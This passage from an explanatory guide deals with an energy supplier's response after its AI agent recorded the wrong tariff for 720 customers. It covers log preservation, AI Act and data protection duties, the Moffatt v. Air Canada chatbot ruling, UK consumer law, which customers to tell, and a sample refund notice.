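- the history of the feature flag, with notes on who decided what and when

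The supplier should also ask the company that hosts the model to keep its logs. Staff can calculate a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for each file and store the copies where the repair program's login has no access. Copying the data should take minutes or hours, so it needn't delay the repair for long.

When the provider of a high-risk AI system investigates a serious incident it has reported, the AI Act requires it to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Turning off a tool with a flag leaves the model and its instructions unchanged, which is one advantage over redeploying immediately.

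Data protection law doesn't require the supplier to erase the mistake from its history. An entry showing that the agent set NIGHT-2 in error on Monday is accurate, as long as nobody could mistake it for the current tariff. But the supplier can't keep everything forever. A customer in England usually has six years to sue over a contract, which may justify keeping the bills and related messages for that long. The supplier should delete conversations that are unrelated to the fault much sooner.

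### Air Canada and its chatbot

A firm may have to honour what its agent tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's website chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

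In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.

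The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada, and it concerned a wrong statement rather than a wrong edit. Its reasoning could easily apply to edits too, since a firm that is responsible for what its software says would struggle to deny responsibility for what it writes in the firm's database. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, while the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

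UK law supports the same conclusion. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become part of the contract if the consumer relied on it. If the supplier's agent told a customer that she was now on NIGHT-1 and then recorded NIGHT-2, the supplier should expect to charge her the NIGHT-1 price. If the agent quoted her a price that doesn't exist, the supplier may have to honour that price or compensate her.

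### Which of the 720 customers to tell

The supplier would be sensible to tell all 720 customers, because each asked for a tariff change and may have received a false confirmation. Data protection law requires it only to reply to those who asked for a correction and to contact any who face a high risk. But Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, also requires suppliers to treat customers fairly and to put mistakes right promptly.

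| Customers | Number | When to tell them | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bill, already paid | 200 | As soon as the supplier knows the right amount, and by Friday | The refund and when it will arrive |
| Wrong bill, not yet paid | 310 | Before Friday's collection | The supplier has cancelled the payment, and a new bill will follow |
| Wrong tariff, no bill | 210 | Before their next bill | The right tariff and its start date |

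A clerk should phone a few customers on Tuesday so that they don't have to wait for an email. These are the customers whose records show that they are in debt, depend on medical equipment or have a prepayment meter. An unexpected £12 could leave such a customer without power, and that risk may be high enough that the law requires the supplier to notify her. The notice must then explain in plain language what the breach was, its likely consequences, what the supplier is doing about it and whom to contact.

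For the customer with account 48213, a useful notice might read:

> On Monday you asked us to move you to our NIGHT-1 tariff. Our automated assistant put you on NIGHT-2 by mistake, so your bill was £92 instead of £80. We have now moved you to NIGHT-1, backdated to the date you asked for. We will return £12 to your bank account by next Tuesday, and you don't need to do anything. If our mistake led to a bank charge, we will refund that too if you call the number on your bill.

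The notice gives both tariffs and both amounts, so she can check the correction herself. It contains no link and no request for her bank details, because criminals often send fake refund emails. Software should fill in the figures from the repaired records, and a person should check a sample of the notices before the supplier sends the rest.

The notice should also go out promptly because, under the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee, a customer can get an immediate refund from her bank if a company collects the wrong amount. If she claims the full £92 on Wednesday and the supplier sends £12 on Thursday, she will have received £12 too much and her £80 bill will be unpaid. The supplier should check for bank claims just before it pays each refund.

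Some customers will have paid too little because the wrong tariff was cheaper. The supplier can usually ask them for the difference, but it would lose money by chasing £12 if a corrected bill and the phone calls that follow cost £60, as assumed earlier. It could write off the difference and tell those customers when the right price will start.
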